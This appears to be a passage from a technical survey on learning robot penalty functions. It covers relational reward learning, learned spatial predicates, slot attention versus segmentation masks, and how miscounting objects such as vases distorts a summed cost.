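In *Sampling-Based Motion Planning with Scene Graphs Under Perception Constraints* (2026), each pair consists of the robot and an object. A network takes the object's class, such as monitor or human, and its position relative to the robot's camera, and predicts a perception penalty for the view. Once trained on common objects, the same network can be used in different buildings.

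Ngui and colleagues compared two designs for their laptop experiments. The first scores only the relation between the robot's gripper and each object, and its inputs include the properties of whatever the gripper carries. The second is a scene graph that also has edges between objects, so it can represent an open cup standing next to a laptop. In one test, the robot had to avoid the laptop only while carrying an open cup. The graph models came close to zero error for a closed cup, where the true penalty was zero everywhere. When the researchers taught the penalty by moving the laptop, the graph models penalised a much wider area than they should have, but the gripper model did not. In both designs, the researchers entered properties such as "open" and "fragile" by hand.

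*GORDON* (2026), which learns a reward from demonstrations, connects every detected object to every other and gives extra weight to objects whose state changes during the task. This weighting makes sense for measuring progress but could be a mistake for a penalty, because a laptop under a cup of water doesn't change until the water lands on it.

### Learning a relational reward from demonstrations

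A designer can write the rule about cups by hand or ask a language model to propose it. A robot might also infer it from people's behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function under which the demonstrated actions are the best ones. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Relational Domains* (Munzer, Piot and colleagues, 2015) presented the first such method for worlds described by objects and predicates. The method was used to learn rewards for completing tasks, but it could also learn penalties, which are negative rewards.

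The test world consists of blocks on a floor. The predicate on(*X*, *Y*) is true if *X* lies on *Y*, and clear(*X*) is true if nothing lies on block *X*. Other predicates give a block's colour or distinguish blocks from the floor. The agent can move a clear block or wait. It receives a reward of 1 in the "stack" task when all the blocks form a single tower, and in the "unstack" task when they all lie on the floor.

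The method first learns a score *q*(*s*, *a*) for each action *a* in each state *s*, such that the demonstrated action gets the highest score. It then treats this score as the action's long-run value, which consists of the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. Subtracting the second part leaves an estimate of the reward:

$$\hat r = q(s,a) - \gamma \max_{b} q(s',b)$$

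where *s'* is the next state and γ the discount factor. For example, let γ be 0.9, and suppose that waiting beside a finished tower scores 10 and the move that completes the tower scores 9. The estimated reward for waiting is 10 − 0.9 × 10 = 1, and for the final move it is 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. This matches the true reward for the task.

Many sets of scores would reproduce the same demonstrations but lead to different rewards. The method chooses among them by adding the same number to all the scores in a state, which doesn't change which action is best there. It searches for the numbers that make the estimated rewards cluster around a few values, because a small decision tree can represent a few values more easily than many.

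Finally, it fits a relational decision tree to these rewards. Each branch tests a formula with variables, such as whether any *X* lies on any *Y*, or counts the objects that satisfy one. Each leaf holds a reward. No test refers to a particular block, so the tree can be used with any number of blocks. In a tree learned for the stack task with five blocks, the highest reward was for waiting when exactly one block was clear, which means all the blocks are in one tower.

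Munzer and colleagues generated 15 demonstrations and 300 random single moves for each run, and repeated every experiment 100 times. Changing the number of blocks between training and testing made almost no difference on the stack task, but clearly lowered performance on unstack. The drop came from the learned trees, most of which rewarded either a particular number of clear blocks or the absence of any block lying on another. With the four blocks used in training, having four clear blocks is equivalent to having no block on another. With six blocks, an agent rewarded for four clear blocks can stop while two blocks still lie on others.

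This is the same ambiguity as with the three blue glass vases, but in a system with perfect perception and a sensible vocabulary. The reward learned from a mix of demonstrations with four and five blocks transferred to six, since "four blocks are clear" is wrong in a world of five. A penalty learned only in rooms with three devices could have the same problem, and varying the number of devices during training would be the remedy.

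When only the number of blocks changed, learning the reward transferred no better than imitating the demonstrated actions directly. Both methods used relational trees, so the relational description alone was enough for this transfer. Learning the reward helped when the researchers changed how the world worked. After 50,000 interactions, they made one block immovable, so the tower had to stand on it. The agent with a learned reward found a new way to build the tower, while the imitator's performance stayed low. This suggests that keeping a cost function's penalty separate from the robot's behaviour is useful mainly when the robot or its surroundings change, and less so when there are more objects.

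A relational reward learned from a few objects can transfer to problems with many more. Five blocks have 501 possible states and 15 blocks have about 6.6 × 10¹³. With a reward learned from four and five blocks and a tree only two levels deep, every action the reward rated best was truly a best action in more than 98% of sampled states with 15 blocks. Training directly on 15 blocks achieved this in at most about 85% of states. A planner using the rewards learned from four and five blocks completed both tasks in over 95% of cases. These results come from a simulated world where the predicates were given and always correct.

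Some rules also concern the order of events, which a reward for single states can't express in general. Xie and colleagues give the example of folding a shirt's sleeves before folding it in half. They also show that a penalty's size may not transfer even when its meaning does. In one example, an agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and must avoid a bad state on the way. A penalty just above 0.16 is enough when a certain chance event has a probability of 0.1, but if that probability is 0.3, the penalty must exceed 0.48. Similarly, a penalty of 5 might keep a steady arm away from the laptop but be too low for a clumsy one.

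*ILCL* (2025) learns rules about order from demonstrations without a template for their form. A robot arm used one of these rules to insert a peg into holes tilted at new angles, but needed four more hours of practice for each one. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) infers short computer programs over a scene graph, and these programs can express both order and limits on quantities.

### Teaching a robot what "above" means

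The predicates described so far were defined in advance. *Learning Perceptual Concepts by Bootstrapping from Human Queries* (Bobu, Paxton and colleagues, 2021) presents a way for a person to teach them to a robot. The person labels scenes 1 or 0 according to whether, say, one object is above another. The robot has to learn a function that maps point clouds (sets of points in space) from its depth camera to a value between 0 and 1. Learning this function directly would take far more labels than a person would want to give.

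The solution uses a simulator, which provides the exact position and size of every object. A small network first learns the concept from these few numbers and a person's labels. It then labels 80,000 random simulated scenes, and a larger network learns from the point clouds of those scenes, so that after training the robot needs only its camera.

Random scenes are a poor source of questions because they rarely show, for example, one object above another. For seven of the nine concepts in the study, random sampling gave only about 8 positive examples for every 100 negative ones. The robot therefore mixed random scenes with scenes where its current network was least certain and with slightly altered copies of known examples of the rarer label. It also asked a few general questions, such as whether the objects' sizes mattered, and used the answers to drop irrelevant inputs.

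After 500 labels, the final networks classified at least 80% of test scenes correctly for most concepts. The researchers estimated that an expert could give these labels in ten minutes. Networks that learned directly from the labelled point clouds eventually reached about 70% on the three simplest concepts but did no better than chance on the other six, which depended on details of shape such as which way a bowl opens. On a real robot arm, the concepts produced good placements for unseen objects, but heavy occlusion could cause failures.

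An accuracy of 80% may still be too low for a penalty. Half of the test scenes were positive, but in a real room, one object is above the other in few pairs. If the classifier wrongly reported "above" for 20% of the negative pairs, the six pairs of cups and devices would produce 1.2 false penalties on average even when every cup stood safely on a shelf. The labels also came from a program rather than from people. Flipping up to 10% of them at random did limited harm and flipping 25% did severe harm, but people's mistakes may not be random.

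People may also mean different things by the same word. The study includes two versions of "above". The first depends on the angle between the vertical and the line joining the objects, and falls to zero at 45 degrees. The second depends on how much the objects' outlines overlap when viewed from overhead. If a robot holds a narrow cup 30 centimetres higher than a 35-centimetre-wide laptop and 25 centimetres to the side of its centre, the cup counts slightly as "above" by the first version and not at all by the second. An owner worried about splashes would prefer the first, but the robot can't learn of that worry from a label for "above".

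### Relations without names

A system can also learn relations without naming them, from what happens when objects touch. In *Relational Learning for Skill Preconditions*, Sharma and Kroemer (2020) simulated about 100,000 pairs of boxes, cylinders and spheres. They pushed one object in each pair and recorded how it moved and turned, and where it touched the other. They trained a network to describe each pair with 256 numbers, giving similar descriptions to pairs that responded similarly to the same pushes.

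The researchers then used these descriptions as the edges of a graph to predict whether a real robot could safely perform an action. In the task closest to avoiding harm, the robot had to predict whether a stack of blocks would remain stable after it removed one. The researchers trained a second network on a small number of real scenes and tested it on blocks of different shapes and sizes. Its F1 score, weighted for the balance of stable and unstable stacks, was 0.919. The best network that used the whole scene without dividing it into objects scored 0.719.

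Replacing the learned descriptions with named directions reduced the score to 0.355. That version divided the space around each object into 26 regions, roughly "above", "above and to the left" and so on. Moving a supporting block a few centimetres could make a stack collapse without changing its description. On an easier task, predicting whether an arm could sweep six objects into line, named directions scored 0.98 when the objects resembled those in training and 0.801 when the sizes were different. The learned relations scored at least 0.95 with the different sizes.

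A cost that adds up pairs of objects may also be too simple for stacks. A model that made a single pass over the pairs scored 0.736 on the new blocks. The better model made two passes, so information about one pair could influence how it treated another. Sharma and Kroemer attribute the gap to the two-pass model's greater capacity. A similar limit would apply to a lid between a cup and a laptop, because the danger then depends on all three objects. Transfer to smaller scenes was also weaker, with the two-pass model scoring only 0.825 on stacks of four blocks after training on stacks of six and seven.

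### Learning predicates from whole rules

Labelling every predicate for every pair of objects takes a lot of work. In *Neuro-Symbolic Predicate Learning for Semantic Safe Robot Control*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) need only labels for whether a photograph satisfies a safety rule. Experts write the rules, an existing detector finds the objects, and a small network gives each predicate a truth value between 0 and 1. The system multiplies these values to represent "and", then combines the groundings of a rule with a smooth maximum.

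If the network gives liquid(cup) a value of 0.9, electronic(laptop) 0.8 and above(cup, laptop) 0.7, the product is about 0.5. Multiplying this by the cost of 5 gives a penalty of about 2.5. Because every step is differentiable, training can use an error in the penalty to correct the predicates that went into it.

As with the rug and the vase, though, the label doesn't show which part was wrong. Suppose all three values are 0.9 for a full cup that stands beside the laptop, and the label is "safe". Each value has the same influence on the product, so training lowers all three, although only "above" was wrong. Other photographs, such as ones where the cup is over the laptop, have to raise "liquid" and "electronic" again.

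This seems to have worked in tests on photographs of a real robot. The system classified 92% of scenes correctly across seven safety tasks, compared with 55% for the better of two vision-language models, which are trained on images and text and can answer questions about a picture. In one test, a hard object above a laptop was unsafe, while a soft one, such as a towel, was safe in the same position. Ye and colleagues report that the system was 100% accurate for both kinds of object. The vision-language model Qwen3.5 called almost everything safe, so it got 96% of the soft objects right and none of the hard ones. With the rules in its prompt, it got 76% of the soft objects and 36% of the hard ones right. Both comparison models were small, at 9 and 4 billion parameters, so the results don't show how the strongest current models would do.

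The learned predicates also stayed accurate on objects absent from training. But the system relied on background knowledge it was given about which objects are hard and which are soft. If that knowledge doesn't include a new object, or if the detector misses the object, the system can fail to detect a violation. It also evaluates single photographs, so it can't predict whether a moving cup is about to pass over the laptop.

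A rule's predicates must be applied to the right objects in the right order. *EmbodimentSemantic* (2026) tested whether vision-language models could list the spatial relations in images of a robot at work. Gemma, Google's family of open models, covered nearly all the types of relation present, with a score of 0.969, but its F1 score was only 0.221 when the test also required the correct pair of objects in the correct order. If a model reverses the pair and reports that the laptop is above the cup, a rule that penalizes a cup above a laptop gives no penalty.

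### What the vocabulary leaves out

The main weakness of relational penalties is that a rule covers only what its predicates can express. Suppose an owner penalises open cups above a laptop but doesn't mind bottles with lids. If the robot has no predicate for lids, the two events have the same description. If the correct penalty is 5 for the cup and 0 for the bottle, and the training data contains equal numbers of each, minimising squared error gives both a cost of 2.5. More examples don't help, because the robot still can't distinguish the two events. A rule that uses liquid(*x*) has a different problem if the predicate's classifier recognises only drinks, since the rule then never applies to a damp sponge.

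One response is to let the system invent new predicates. Athalye, Kumar and colleagues (*From Pixels to Predicates*, 2025) give a vision-language model images from fewer than 15 demonstrations and prompt it to propose facts that might matter. A program replaces the objects in each fact with variables to form predicates, and a search selects a small set of them. A real robot using these predicates completed long cleaning tasks in rooms with different objects and layouts.

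However, the method keeps predicates that make planning efficient, which is the wrong criterion for a penalty. It might drop a predicate for lids because a lid makes no difference to how the robot carries a bottle to the kitchen. *ExoPredicator* (2025) also selects predicates by how well they help a planner find plans like those in the demonstrations. A version for cost functions would have to select predicates that distinguish harmful events from harmless ones, which requires examples of harm.

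Uncertainty is another problem. When the vision-language model in Athalye and colleagues' system answers "unknown", the system records the predicate as false. Under the rule about cups, a robot that can't tell whether a mug is full would incur no penalty for carrying it over a laptop. Recording "unknown" as true would protect the laptop, but the robot would make many detours with empty mugs.

Other methods build predicates from data without querying a language model. *Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning* (2025) groups the relative positions that recur in demonstrations and treats each group as a possible relation. If nobody holds a cup over a laptop in the demonstrations, no group will represent that relation.

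According to Wang and colleagues, predicates proposed by a language model depend heavily on the wording of the prompt and can be unreliable in cluttered scenes, while searching for predicates in the data is slow because there are so many combinations. Just 20 candidate predicates give more than a million possible sets. Their method takes rough proposals from a language model and corrects them using the training error of the resulting classifiers. It learned three to four times faster than methods that search the data alone, and its success rate was two to four times that of methods that rely on the language model alone.

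Wang and colleagues' method invents predicates only for facts that can change during a task, such as whether a toy is in a box. They assume that the designer supplies the predicates for fixed properties such as colour and size. Being electronic or fragile is also a fixed property, so the designer would still have to supply the predicates that decide whether a penalty covers a new tablet or vase.

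## How a scene is divided into objects, and what errors do to the penalty

The per-object function *g* and the relational rules both start from a list of objects. A camera supplies only pixels, so an earlier step has to separate the pixels that belong to the vase from those that belong to the shelf behind it. A segmentation model learns to do this from images that come with outlines, while a slot-based network learns without them.

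### Slot attention

Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020), in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*, introduced the method behind most slot-based networks. An encoder first turns the image into feature vectors $x_n$, each describing one small patch. The slots $s_k$ start as random draws from a single learned distribution, so none of them has a fixed role such as holding vases. The network then computes a match score $m_{nk}$ between every patch and every slot, and turns the scores into shares:

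$$a_{nk} = \frac{e^{m_{nk}}}{\sum_{l} e^{m_{nl}}}$$

If a patch of the vase scores 2 with one slot and 0 with two others, the shares are about 79%, 11% and 11%. A patch's shares add up to 100%, so one slot's share can rise only if another's falls.

Each slot then takes an average of the patches, weighted by its shares:

$$u_k = \frac{\sum_n a_{nk}\, v(x_n)}{\sum_n a_{nk}}$$

Here *v* is a learned linear map. A small recurrent network combines $u_k$ with the slot's previous value. A slot that began slightly closer to the vase's patches now resembles them more, so it gets larger shares of them in the next round. Locatello and colleagues used three rounds. The procedure resembles k-means clustering, which alternates between assigning points to the nearest centre and moving each centre to the mean of its points.

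A decoder turns each slot into a small picture with a mask, then blends the pictures into one image. Training adjusts the whole network to reduce the squared difference between this image and the original. On rendered scenes of simple solids, the masks scored 98.8 out of 100 for agreement with the true objects. All slots share the same weights, so a designer can add slots for a room with more objects without retraining.

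### What reconstruction leaves open

The network divides the image in whatever way helps it reconstruct the pixels, because nothing in this training defines an object. Large surfaces dominate the reconstruction error. If a vase covers 1% of the image and the wall covers 50%, the error per pixel must be 50 times as large on the vase to count as much as the error on the wall.

The training also contains no information about harm. If a glass vase and a plastic vase look the same on camera, the network can redraw both from the same vector, so training does not push it to give them different vectors.

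Zimmermann, van Steenkiste and colleagues (2023), in *Sensitivity of Slot-Based Object-Centric Models to their Number of Slots*, ask whether a tree is one object or whether each branch and leaf is a separate object. Reconstruction can't determine which division is right, and better reconstruction is a poor sign that a network has found the objects people would name. In their experiments, reconstruction quality had a correlation of only 0.45 with overall agreement with the true objects, but 0.88 with a narrower measure that can be high even when an object is split into pieces.

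Changing the training task can change how a scene is divided. The networks split objects much less when they had to predict how a scene looks from another camera position. The researchers suspect that separate slots for an object's parts bring no advantage in this task, because a camera always views all the parts from the same position.

Photographs are harder to divide into objects than rendered solids. *Mask-supervised Object-centric Representation Learning with LeJEPA* (Geusen and Konukoglu, 2026) reports that networks that learn both the division and the object vectors from scratch on natural images produce regions that don't match objects. The slot methods that divide photographs well rely on a frozen encoder already trained on millions of images.

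### Masks from a segmentation model

The alternative is to take masks from a segmentation model and encode each masked object separately. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) compared three slot methods with two segmentation models, SAM and HQES, which outline objects without naming them. The test images came from two datasets of 3D-scanned objects on detailed backgrounds, MOVi-C with 3 to 10 objects per image and MOVi-E with 11 to 23.

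They used two scores. The foreground adjusted Rand index (FG-ARI) measures how well the predicted and true masks agree on which pairs of object pixels belong together. Random grouping scores about 0 and perfect agreement scores 100. Mean best overlap (mBO) is calculated by taking the predicted mask that best fits each true object, dividing the area they share by the area they cover together, and averaging the results over the objects.

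| Method | MOVi-C: FG-ARI | MOVi-C: mBO | MOVi-E: FG-ARI | MOVi-E: mBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlotDiffusion (slots) | 66.9 | 43.6 | 67.6 | 26.4 |
| Dinosaur (slots) | 67.0 | 34.5 | 71.1 | 24.2 |
| FT-Dinosaur (slots) | 73.3 | 44.2 | 71.1 | 29.9 |
| HQES (segmentation) | 79.3 | 65.4 | 87.2 | 63.8 |
| SAM (segmentation) | 79.7 | 73.5 | 84.7 | 69.7 |

The gap between slot methods and SAM is widest on mBO in crowded scenes, where the best slot method scores 29.9 and SAM scores 69.7. FG-ARI ignores background pixels, so it doesn't penalize a mask that spills from the vase onto the wall. The spill does lower mBO, and it adds information about the wall to the vase's vector.

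Slot methods have improved since. *When Slots Compete* (Chatzisavvas, Rigas and colleagues, 2026) reports a best mBO of 41.39 on MOVi-E, still far below both segmentation models. A designer who only needs a list of objects has little reason to start with slots.

However, neither score measures whether each object has exactly one entry, as a summed cost requires. If a model cuts a vase into a piece with 90% of its area and another with 10%, the best overlap is still 0.9, but the vase now has two entries in the list. Chatzisavvas and colleagues don't use FG-ARI to compare methods because it favours models that merge objects. In one of their tests on MOVi-E, merging slots raised FG-ARI from 32.24 to 64.11.

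### Choosing the mask that matters

Rubinstein and colleagues then tested whether masks protect a classifier from misleading backgrounds, such as a bird in an unusual setting. They painted everything outside a mask grey, cropped the image to the object, and gave the result to CLIP, a model that matches images with text. But an image has many masks, and only one covers the object in question.

They tried two ways of choosing it. One picks the mask that makes the correct label most probable, which is possible only if someone already knows the answer. The other picks the mask about which a group of classifiers is most certain. With masks from HQES, the accuracies were:

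| Test | Whole image | Mask chosen with the correct label | Mask chosen by certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (worst group) | 83.6% | 96.0% | 86.8% |
| UrbanCars (worst group) | 87.2% | 100.0% | 95.2% |
| ImageNet-9, mixed backgrounds | 91.9% | 95.2% | 88.6% |
| ImageNet-D, backgrounds | 17.6% | 68.0% | 60.4% |

Using the label to choose the right mask almost eliminates the background problem on some of these tests. Much of the gain is lost when the label isn't available, and on ImageNet-9 the results are then worse with masks than without them. Rubinstein and colleagues conclude that separating objects is largely solved and that selecting the relevant one remains a key challenge. An ordinary test of selection would not have revealed this, since the two methods scored 90.1 and 89.6 out of 100 at telling foreground objects from background.

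A summed cost scores every mask instead of choosing one, so *g* must return almost zero for each patch of wall, shadow and carpet that the segmentation model outlines. The system still has to choose a mask during training, because it must trace a person's feedback to one of them.

Accuracy also depends on how the system applies the mask. With the correct mask, accuracy on Waterbirds was 96.0% when the researchers painted the background grey, but 89.1% when they left it visible and only marked the object's position. CLIP recognised animals in their usual surroundings 15.0 percentage points more often than animals in unusual ones, and 8.5 points of that gap remained even on a grey background. Rubinstein and colleagues think the animals photographed in unusual surroundings may be harder to recognise.

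### Two vases, miscounted

Suppose a room contains vases A and B, and *g* assigns a cost of 10 to any entry that shows a broken vase. Errors in the list change the total as follows:

| List of objects | Total if only A breaks | Total if both break |
|---|---|---|
| Correct: A, B | 10 | 20 |
| A split over two slots: A₁, A₂, B | 20 | 30 |
| A and B merged in one slot | 10 | 10 |
| A missed: B | 0 | 10 |
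| A joined to the curtain: curtain with A, B | 0 to 10 | 10 to 20 |

The range in the last row depends on how much the vase contributes to the vector. A slot averages its patches, so if 90 patches come from the curtain and 10 from the vase, the vase contributes a tenth of the average. If *g* responds in proportion, the penalty for breaking the vase is 1.

Suppose the owner sets a penalty budget of 15, enough for one accident but not two. If the vases share a slot, the robot can break both and stay within budget. If A is split, breaking it alone exceeds the budget, and the robot may give up on a task the owner would have allowed. Splitting also distorts choices between objects. If the robot must hit either vase A or a bowl with a penalty of 15, it will hit the bowl, because the split vase's penalty is counted as 20. Taking the maximum would remove the double counting, but it would also ignore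 the second vase when both break.

Misses and splits can also cancel out on average. If the system misses one vase in ten and splits another one in ten in two, the mean penalty for a broken vase is still 10, although the penalty is 0 for a missed vase and 20 for a split one.

Splitting an object across slots can also go unnoticed in training, because the cost function can still be accurate on every training example. Suppose every training vase fills two slots and its total penalty should be 10. Then *g* can fit the data by assigning 5 to each slot. The same *g* gives a total of 5 to a new vase that fits in one slot and 15 to a large one that fills three, though both should get 10.

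### When slots split and merge objects

The number of slots is one cause of these errors. Zimmermann and colleagues trained slot attention with many slot counts on scenes that needed at most 11 slots, including one for the background. They used two measures based on pairs of pixels to tell the errors apart. Precision is the share of pairs grouped together by the model that belong to the same object, so merging objects lowers it. Recall is the share of pairs from the same object that the model groups together, so splitting an object lowers it.

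When the model was trained with too many slots, precision stayed high but recall fell. The model used the spare slots to represent the sides of a cube separately. With too few slots, both measures fell because the model merged some objects and split others. In a room with several vases, the penalty could then count one vase twice and two others as one.

When a model was trained with a poorly chosen number of slots, changing the number afterward did not fix the problem. But a model trained with about the right number could be given extra slots at test time with little effect. The researchers therefore suggest training on scenes with a known maximum number of objects, then providing many more slots when the model is used. Homes are a difficult case because the number of objects varies so much, from an empty hallway to a full kitchen counter.

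Chatzisavvas and colleagues try to repair splits by merging slots. Their method measures how much each pair of slots overlaps in the image and merges the pair that overlaps most, giving more weight to the slot that covers more of the image. It repeats this until no pair's overlap exceeds a threshold. Adding the method to Dinosaur during training raised mBO on MOVi-C from 42.4 to 48.35. In a test on photographs, deleting the surplus slots instead of merging them brought almost no improvement, which suggests that both slots held useful information about the object.

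The paper's picture-editing examples show a problem similar to double counting in a cost function. Deleting one slot to remove an object left part of the object behind, because other slots also described it. After those slots were merged, deletion removed the whole object. But the method looks for slots that compete for the same pixels. If one slot holds the neck of a vase and another the body, they hardly overlap, so the cost function would still count the vase twice.

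Merging can also come from training a network to recognise classes. Singh, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *GLASS*, guided slots with masks for semantic classes such as "dog" or "car". This reduced splitting, but on its own it pushed slots towards covering a whole class instead of one instance, so two vases side by side would share an entry. To keep instances apart, they also trained the model to reconstruct encoder features.

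### A good mask with a poor vector

Even a correctly outlined object can have a vector that is useless to *g*. In *Evaluating Object-Centric Models beyond Object Discovery*, Singh, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2026) connected slot networks to language models and asked questions about images. FT-Dinosaur had the best masks of the four networks in one comparison but answered the fewest questions correctly on a general test, 60.97% compared with 65.75% for the highest-scoring network.

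Correct answers often relied on slots that didn't cover the relevant objects. The researchers measured which slots most influenced each answer and how much those slots overlapped the relevant objects. Their best network answered 67.58% of these questions correctly with the smaller language model, but the score was 13.91% when each correct answer was weighted by this overlap. A language model can use information from any slot because it reads them all together, whereas a per-object *g* reads one slot at a time. If the slot for the shelf holds the evidence that the vase is cracked, the vase's own slot may get no penalty.

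Unfamiliar objects make this more likely. Dittadi, Papa and colleagues (2022), in *Generalization and Robustness Implications in Object-Centric Learning*, trained four earlier types of object-centric network on five sets of synthetic images, then gave one object in each scene a new colour, texture or shape. The networks usually still separated the changed object from the others. Their predictions about the other objects were hardly less accurate, but those about the changed object were often much worse.

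Retraining the small network that read the object vectors brought no significant improvement, so the problem was in the vectors. If this happens with a red vase, the system lists the vase correctly but *g* receives misleading numbers, and more feedback about red vases won't fix that while the encoder stays the same. Among changes to the whole image, hiding part of the scene behind a grey square did little damage to the masks, while cropping and enlarging the image often did a lot.

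An unfamiliar object can also disrupt the entries for other objects in the list. *Generalization properties of contrastive world models* (Ramakrishnan, Cotton and colleagues, 2024) tested a network that learns to predict how objects move instead of how to redraw them. When objects had new colours or shapes, the network's feature maps mixed several objects together. When one object moved, the network also changed its entries for others, and a cost summed over objects would have penalized all of these changes. The study used simple shapes on a small grid, and the network is now old.

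### Matching a vase with its remains

Since *g* compares an object before and after the robot acts, the system has to match the slots that describe the same object. Slots start with random values and have no fixed order, so a vase may be in slot 2 before the action and slot 5 afterwards. A standard solution is to pair the slots from before and after so that the total distance between paired vectors is as small as possible. If this pairs a red vase with a blue one by mistake, *g* receives a colour change that never happened.

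Matching requires different vectors for two nearly identical vases, but transferring a penalty requires similar ones. Geusen and Konukoglu train an encoder with two outputs to meet both needs. The first gives similar vectors to objects with the same meaning, and the second separates every object in an image from its neighbours, including others of the same category. They also paste objects into other images during training, so that an object's vector depends less on its surroundings. A cost function could use the first output for *g* and the second for matching, although they didn't test this.

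Matching is hardest when an object breaks, which is when the penalty matters most. *Tracking and Understanding Object Transformations* (2025) reports that *SAM 2*, a widely used successor to SAM that follows objects through video, struggles when a transformation changes an object's appearance, as do its variants. *Taking Apart and Putting Together* (Gardenal, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which someone takes a coffee pot apart. The tracker first treats the separated pieces as one object and then loses some of them. *Tracking Objects Through Assembly and Decomposition* (Lam, Sun and Hariharan, 2026) reports that trackers that follow everything in a scene treat such pieces as new objects.

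Each of these outcomes changes the penalty for a shattered vase. If the tracker loses the vase, there is no "after" vector, and the designer needs a default penalty. With a default of 0, destroying a vase so thoroughly that the tracker loses it adds no penalty. With a default of 10, putting the vase in a cupboard gets the same penalty as breaking it. If the tracker instead lists twenty shards as new objects and *g* scores each as a broken vase, the total penalty is 200.

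A record of which pieces came from which object would let the designer penalize the broken vase only once. Gardenal and colleagues build such a record by checking whether a tracked mask has split into separate parts. A mask also splits when a hand passes in front of the vase, so their system picks points on each part and uses a segmentation model to outline the object at those points. The model should outline the whole vase from either part if the vase is only partly hidden, but only the piece containing the points if the vase has broken. A vision-language model then checks the most likely explanation and names the event.

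Lam and colleagues look for pieces that appear partway through a video, and play the video backwards to find objects that join together. On 97 videos with 302 such events, their system found 57.9% at the right time, compared with 26.5% for the system from *Tracking and Understanding Object Transformations*.

The earlier system processes about one frame every five seconds, and a vase falls from a one-metre-high table in less than half a second, so the system could score recordings for training but couldn't warn a moving robot in time. Gardenal and colleagues' method is 6 to 15 times faster than earlier ones.

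An object can separate into parts without being damaged. Unscrewing a coffee pot and smashing a vase both turn one object into several, so the cost function must also depend on what kind of event occurred.

### Liquids, piles, sets and parts

Some things, such as water, have no correct division into objects for even a perfect segmentation model to find. The model usually includes the water in a glass in the glass's mask. After a spill, the glass is intact, and the model may list the puddle as a new object, treat it as part of the tabletop or, if it is clear and thin, miss it. *g* can penalise the puddle as an object only in the first case, and that object has no "before" vector.

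The total penalty for a pile depends on how finely the system divides it. Suppose the penalty for scattering one sweet is 0.5. Scattering a heap of thirty then has a penalty of 15 if each sweet counts as an object, but only 0.5 if the heap is one object and *g* scores it like a single sweet. The segmentation may change as the robot approaches, because sweets that blend together from across the room become distinct up close, and the same movement would then have a penalty thirty times as high.

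In a set, as with the two spare keys, an object's value depends on the others. A box of six plain glasses is worth nearly as much with five. A chess set without a king is close to useless, but if the 32 pieces are listed separately, the penalty for losing the king is only the penalty for losing one small piece of wood. If the list has a single entry for the whole set, losing a king barely changes the set's vector, since most of the pixels stay the same.

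Listing an object's parts alongside the whole causes double counting. If a list contains a teapot, its lid and its handle, one broken teapot could be penalized three times. Listing only the whole avoids this, but a chipped lid may go unnoticed because it is a small change in a large object. A designer could record which parts belong to which whole and apply a single penalty when the whole breaks, while still penalizing a part that breaks alone.

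A model should divide a scene into the units the owner would use to count a loss, but an image doesn't show what those units are. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that an extra input should control how finely a model divides a scene. In their tests on video, boxes around the objects in the first frame reduced splitting. An owner could likewise draw one box around the chess set and one around each of the six glasses. But if every new possession needs its own box, the owner again has to list objects by hand.

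## How objects are grouped into kinds

Even a perfect segmentation only separates individual objects. A mask or slot picks out the red vase but doesn't assign it to a kind, and the slot's number doesn't indicate the kind because slots have no fixed order.

The shared function *g* computes a penalty directly from the vectors, without using kinds, so an object halfway between a vase and a cushion can get a penalty somewhere in between. Another approach assigns each object to a kind and gives every member the same penalty. A penalty learned from one broken vase then applies to every vase, and a designer can inspect the list of kinds and correct a penalty in one place. But an object assigned to the wrong kind gets a completely wrong penalty, whereas *g* might have been only slightly off. A language model can supply named kinds, but three older methods need only vectors or labels.

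### Prototypes, clusters and labels

A prototype is the average vector of a kind's known members:

$$p_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i \in k} z_i$$

The prototype of kind *k* is the average of the encoder's embeddings of its $n_k$ known members. A new object joins the kind whose prototype is nearest. Three vases are enough to compute a prototype, and adding a kind doesn't require retraining the encoder. However, an average describes some kinds badly. If half the known vases are tall and thin and the other half are squat, their average may lie closer to a jug than to any of the vases.

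Clustering finds kinds without labels. A robot can run k-means on the vectors of all the objects it has encountered and use each cluster centre as a prototype. A penalty for breaking one object then applies to its whole cluster. The designer usually has to choose the number of clusters. Having too few gives vases and jugs the same penalty, while having too many separates blue vases from red ones.

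A codebook is a list of prototypes that a network learns during training. *MetaSlot* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) added a codebook of 512 prototypes to slot attention. Each slot matches its nearest prototype, and each prototype moves a little towards the average of the slots that match it. If no slot has matched a prototype for a long time, the system replaces it with the slot that least resembles the prototypes in use. Some prototypes came to stand for recognisable kinds. Number 268, for example, stood for keyboards, and number 240 for umbrellas. Even so, a small network given the finished slots from everyday photographs named the correct category only 36% of the time, compared with 33% for slots from Dinosaur.

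*MetaSlot* also treats slots that match the same prototype as duplicates and keeps only the first. This fixes the error when one vase is split over two slots, but it could also remove the slot of a second, real vase that matches the same prototype, and a summed cost would then miss that vase. A system that uses prototypes to assign penalties should therefore let several objects share a prototype.

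A classifier learns the boundaries between kinds from examples that people have labelled, so the labels determine which differences matter and which kinds it can name. *Deep Object-Centric Representations for Generalizable Robot Learning* (Devin, Abbeel and colleagues, 2017) describes a detector trained on a large set of labelled photographs. It labelled a dustpan as a spoon, didn't distinguish mugs from cups, and didn't label limes because the dataset had no category for them.

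### How the scale of one axis decides the kind

All three methods, like the penalty from *g*, depend on how much weight the vectors give to each property. Suppose each object's vector has one number for colour, from 0 for blue to 10 for red, and one for shape, from 0 for low and wide to 10 for tall and narrow. The robot has broken three blue vases, at (1, 8), (2, 7) and (3, 9), so the prototype for vases is (2, 8). It has also knocked over red cushions without harm, and their prototype is (8, 3).

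The robot then encounters a red vase at (8, 8) and a blue cushion at (2, 3). The table gives their distances to both prototypes, first with the original colour values and then with those values halved.

| Colour axis | New object | Distance to vases | Distance to cushions | Joins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full size | Red vase | 6 | 5 | Cushions |
| Full size | Blue cushion | 5 | 6 | Vases |
| Halved | Red vase | 3 | 5 | Vases |
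| Halved | Blue cushion | 5 | 3 | Cushions |

With the colour axis at full size, the robot avoids the blue cushion and breaks the red vase. Halving the axis reverses both decisions, even though the objects and penalties stay the same. The decisions switch when the axis shrinks to five sixths of its original size.

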